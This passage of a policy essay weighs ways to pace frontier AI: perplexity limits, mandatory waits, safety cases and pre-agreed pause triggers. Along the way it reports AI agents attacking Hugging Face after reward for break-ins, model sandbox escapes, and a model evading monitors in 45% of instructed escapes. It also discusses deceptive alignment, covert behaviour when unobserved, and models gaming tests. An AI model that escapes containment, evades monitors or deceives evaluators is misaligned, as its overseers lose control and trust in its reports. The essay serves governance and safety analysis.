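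They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that AI developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large amount of data, so better prediction is a good sign of progress.

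A language model reads one word fragment at a time and gives a probability to every possible next fragment. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model gave the correct fragment a 50% chance every time, its perplexity would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options.

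overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of Pachocki's figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which is equivalent to giving the correct fragment a 37% chance each time. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, or 40%. The model that began producing major results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, which is close to 50%.

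A limit on perplexity has a clear advantage over a limit on computing power because it can account for better algorithms. If one produces a stronger model with the same chips, the model's perplexity will usually fall. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter who for this reason considers perplexity much better than computing power alone, though not necessarily the right measure for pacing. Mowshowitz thinks it is a good candidate for one such measure.

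Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning and that a limit on loss would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning.

Loss measures a model after pretraining, when it has only learned to predict text and before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems, write code and work as an assistant. Kaplan's best example, reported in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), is that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit on loss alone would not have distinguished between them.

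A limit on pretraining, though meant to reduce danger, would probably lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. The Hugging Face attack partly supports this view, since OpenAI found that its reinforcement learning had rewarded agents for breaking into places they were not supposed to enter.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen about 52% as fast as capability at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). At that rate, an improvement that now takes a year would take about 23 months (between 16 and 34). Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models. Companies would also probably work harder on reinforcement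 learning if it were the main way left to improve, which would make the slowdown smaller. Even so, a limit that nearly halved the rate of progress would give safety researchers a lot of time.

The companies would also need a common way to measure perplexity. OpenAI and Anthropic each test models on their own private code, so their scores are not comparable. A developer could also stay under a limit by testing its model on text that is unusually hard to predict. Evaluators inside the companies could instead test every model on the same secret collection of text. They would need to measure loss per character, because different models divide text into different fragments. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that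 broke it.

Checking whether a model has reached the limit does not require judging its alignment. But under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, developers would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a certain milestone. Researchers can measure part of that ability without knowing whether any model is misaligned. For example, they can tell a model to escape from a sandbox and see how often the monitor notices, as AISI did. However, an instructed escape may be easier or harder to notice than one a model attempts without instruction.

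A law can also limit capability by listing prohibited traits instead of setting a score. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent AI, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. Because these traits serve as a legal proxy for danger, the government could act against a system that had one without proving that the system was misaligned or waiting for it to become superintelligent.

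A proxy like this can easily be too broad. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill would outlaw existing systems. A narrower list would avoid that, but could miss dangerous systems that have none of the listed traits. In November, Casar called a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. It would cover only recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

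### Fixed delays and outside tests

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also worries about recursive self-improvement, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes requiring developers to wait before they use a much stronger new model to help build its successor. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days.

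A fixed wait like this slows development most when AI self-improvement is fastest, without anyone having to notice the acceleration and decide to act. Suppose a company takes six months to build each new model. A 60-day wait would lengthen that by at most a third, and by less if people continued the research without the new model's help. If AI had shortened the process to one month, the same wait could triple that to three months.

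Inspectors would need to know when training ended, whether the new model was enough of an advance for the rule to apply, and how the company was using it. The last could be difficult to determine. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's voluntary version bans research meant to make future models more capable but allows work on safety and security. Some work improves both safety and capability. For instance, when OpenAI trained its long-running model to remember instructions better, the model stayed aligned for longer and presumably became more useful too.

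Evaluators with the same access as employees could check much of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that these evaluators monitor how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. None of these measures shows whether a model is aligned, although good oversight makes it easier to find out.

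Evidence about alignment matters more when the wait ends. Amodei's plan, as Parekh summarizes it, includes mandatory tests by the government or licensed testers, who could block both releases and training inside the company. It also includes capability thresholds that a model could pass only with matching improvements in safety and security. The testers' strongest grounds for blocking a model would often be evidence that it was misaligned.

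In the two-developer model, suppose the risk of a shared flaw is 8%. A compulsory wait gives both developers time to run a test that catches 90% of misaligned systems and wrongly flags 5% of aligned ones. If they share the result and both hold back after a flag, each gains 0.36 on average, before subtracting the cost of the wait. Without the test, they deploy when the wait ends and each loses 0.34 on average, the same as if they had deployed earlier, again before subtracting that cost.

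A delay can help even if alignment tests don't improve. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to move staff to security and monitoring. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay, so it is a small example of a developer holding back without having found a misaligned model.

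Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days before using a new model to improve the next one, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommends for everyone. He says the wait may get longer. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. A law imposing the same wait on every company near the frontier would remove some of that pressure.

Critics question whether companies should have so much influence over such a law. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Amodei had mentioned earlier accusations of this kind in his September essay. Writing about that essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agreed that competition makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry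 should police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

The wait itself doesn't obviously favour Anthropic. It applies only to companies at or near the frontier, and it hurts the leader more than a follower, who can use the time to catch up. Other parts of the plan are easier to exploit. A company that helps write the tests could favour ones that its own models pass, and a fixed capability limit could keep competitors from overtaking the leader. These are good reasons to have someone other than the companies set the limits and choose the tests, but they don't show that a limit requires detecting misalignment.

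### No use until somebody clears the system

A stricter agreement would shift the burden of proof to developers. A developer could not use a system until a regulator accepted a safety case for it, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use.

The regulator would also have to check that the developer kept to the conditions in the safety case. Scher and Thiergart say this means monitoring every running copy of the model. Their most promising suggestion is to use strong security to keep the model's weights inside one data centre and watch that data centre closely.

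A safety case can argue that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, or that it could not get past the barriers around it, without showing that the system is aligned. The first argument, which METR found the most convincing in Anthropic's safety case, will no longer hold as models improve, and the escapes by OpenAI's models in 2026 showed how hard it can be to contain even current ones. The developer of a very capable system would eventually have to rely much more on evidence that the system is aligned.

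A reversed burden of proof can require better evidence than ordinary detection does. Suppose a regulator initially puts the chance that a system is misaligned at 20% and will clear it only if that estimate falls to 1%. If a test wrongly flags 5% of aligned systems, it must catch about 96% of misaligned ones for a pass to lower the estimate that far. If more than about 4% of misaligned systems could recognise every test and behave well in it, no amount of behavioural testing would satisfy the regulator.

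A regulator that kept to this standard might block every highly capable system for years. Developers could reasonably complain if most of those systems were aligned, and no general-purpose proof of alignment exists to show whether they were.

### Triggers agreed before the evidence arrives

Developers could also keep building AI for now but agree in advance what evidence would make them stop. As a first step towards this, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger suggested in 2022 that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic commit to monitoring their models for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears aligned because it is gaming its training to achieve some other goal. They would also run experiments to predict when deceptive alignment might appear.

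Hubinger expected people to disagree about how likely deceptive alignment was but to agree that it would be very bad. He was almost certain that experiments at the time would find nothing, but he wanted researchers to work out what a convincing demonstration would look like before they saw one. He doubted that developers could train deception out of a model that had it. A demonstration could still be useful, because developers might then switch to a different way of building AI.

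A commitment to monitor becomes a trigger if the developers also promise to act on the evidence they find. They can best agree on what evidence counts before anyone knows whose model will produce it, since no company can then argue for a definition that spares its own model. A trigger also reduces the common knowledge problem, because each developer already knows how the others have promised to respond. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts is an example of a trigger within one company.

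Writing a good definition is hard. Hubinger suggested that a model whose behaviour changes substantially when nobody is overseeing it is clearly only pretending to be aligned. A reader objected that people behave differently in front of their boss than at home without meaning to deceive anyone, and Hubinger agreed that his claim was a bit too strong. Read literally, his criterion might have nearly set off a trigger in 2025, when OpenAI's o3 acted covertly more often after researchers removed its remarks about being tested. If most frontier models behave like this, such a trigger amounts to a general halt. A definition that requires proof of an ulterior goal may never be met, because a model could hide the goal.

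Developers could avoid this problem by agreeing to pause based on how well they can monitor a model. Suppose they had agreed to pause if a model told to escape from a standard sandbox got past the monitor in more than a quarter of its attempts. In AISI's weakest sandbox, earlier models stayed below 15%, but the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 reached 45%, which would have triggered a pause. In the sandbox that required the most complicated steps, the monitor caught almost every escape, so nobody would have had to pause. The developers would therefore have to agree in advance on the sandbox and the monitor as well as the threshold, but they would not have to agree on whether Mythos 5.2 was misaligned.

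### Who would accept a limit without evidence of misalignment?

These agreements may all be possible in principle but still attract too little support. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments already have substantial political will, and MIRI's researchers acknowledge that their treaty does not yet have it. If nobody has demonstrated the danger, companies will be reluctant to give up large profits, and governments will be reluctant to risk falling behind. Clear evidence of misalignment could provide the missing support. On this view, detecting misalignment matters more for persuading governments and companies to sign an agreement than for enforcing it.

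Such evidence doesn't have to identify a particular misaligned system. MIRI's researchers argue that developers build AI with an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, so engineers have no line of code to correct if the system behaves badly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports Pachocki's belief that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This judgement about the whole industry could justify a limit even if no model had failed a test.

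The two-developer model supports this, since a shared belief that the risk is 20% can be enough for both developers to hold back, even if neither knows whether its own system has the flaw. But by relying on general evidence, they would also give up the benefits in the 80% of cases where the systems are safe, which a perfect test would let them keep.

Some people may also support a limit because of concerns unrelated to alignment, such as the misuse of AI or tension between countries. MIRI's researchers expect these concerns to broaden support for a halt. Broader support should make agreement easier, though people who accept a limit for different reasons may later disagree about when to lift it.

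By late 2026, general evidence had persuaded some people inside the industry. In July, as Constantin mentions, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. One of his main reasons was that AI had begun advancing drastically faster that summer.

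This support is hard to separate from evidence about particular systems. The letter came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the attack had been public for weeks when Amodei published his essay. The letter also asked for tools to slow development, a smaller request than an immediate limit. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does not believe that, so he thinks the general evidence justifies slowing down but not stopping.

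People who accept a limit still need to know when it will end. MIRI's treaty would last until AI development could continue without the risks the treaty is meant to prevent. Pachocki would have developers wait for better monitoring, and Amodei says Anthropic will extend its six-week delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. A limit can end for reasons other than better alignment tests, such as improved containment. But if the worry was misalignment and nobody has become better at detecting it, lifting the limit brings back much of the original risk.

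The prospect of better tests also affects whether developers accept the limit. Suppose the risk of a shared flaw is only 3%. If two developers both deploy immediately, each gains 0.19 on average. They could instead wait for a perfect test, but the value of an aligned system falls by 10% each year. If researchers have a 25% chance each year of producing the test, waiting is worth 0.34 to each developer, so both should prefer a binding limit to immediate deployment. If the chance is only 5% a year, waiting is worth 0.15 and they should prefer to deploy. If the risk of a shared flaw is 20%, each developer loses 1.60 on average when both deploy, so holding back is better for both even if researchers never produce the test.
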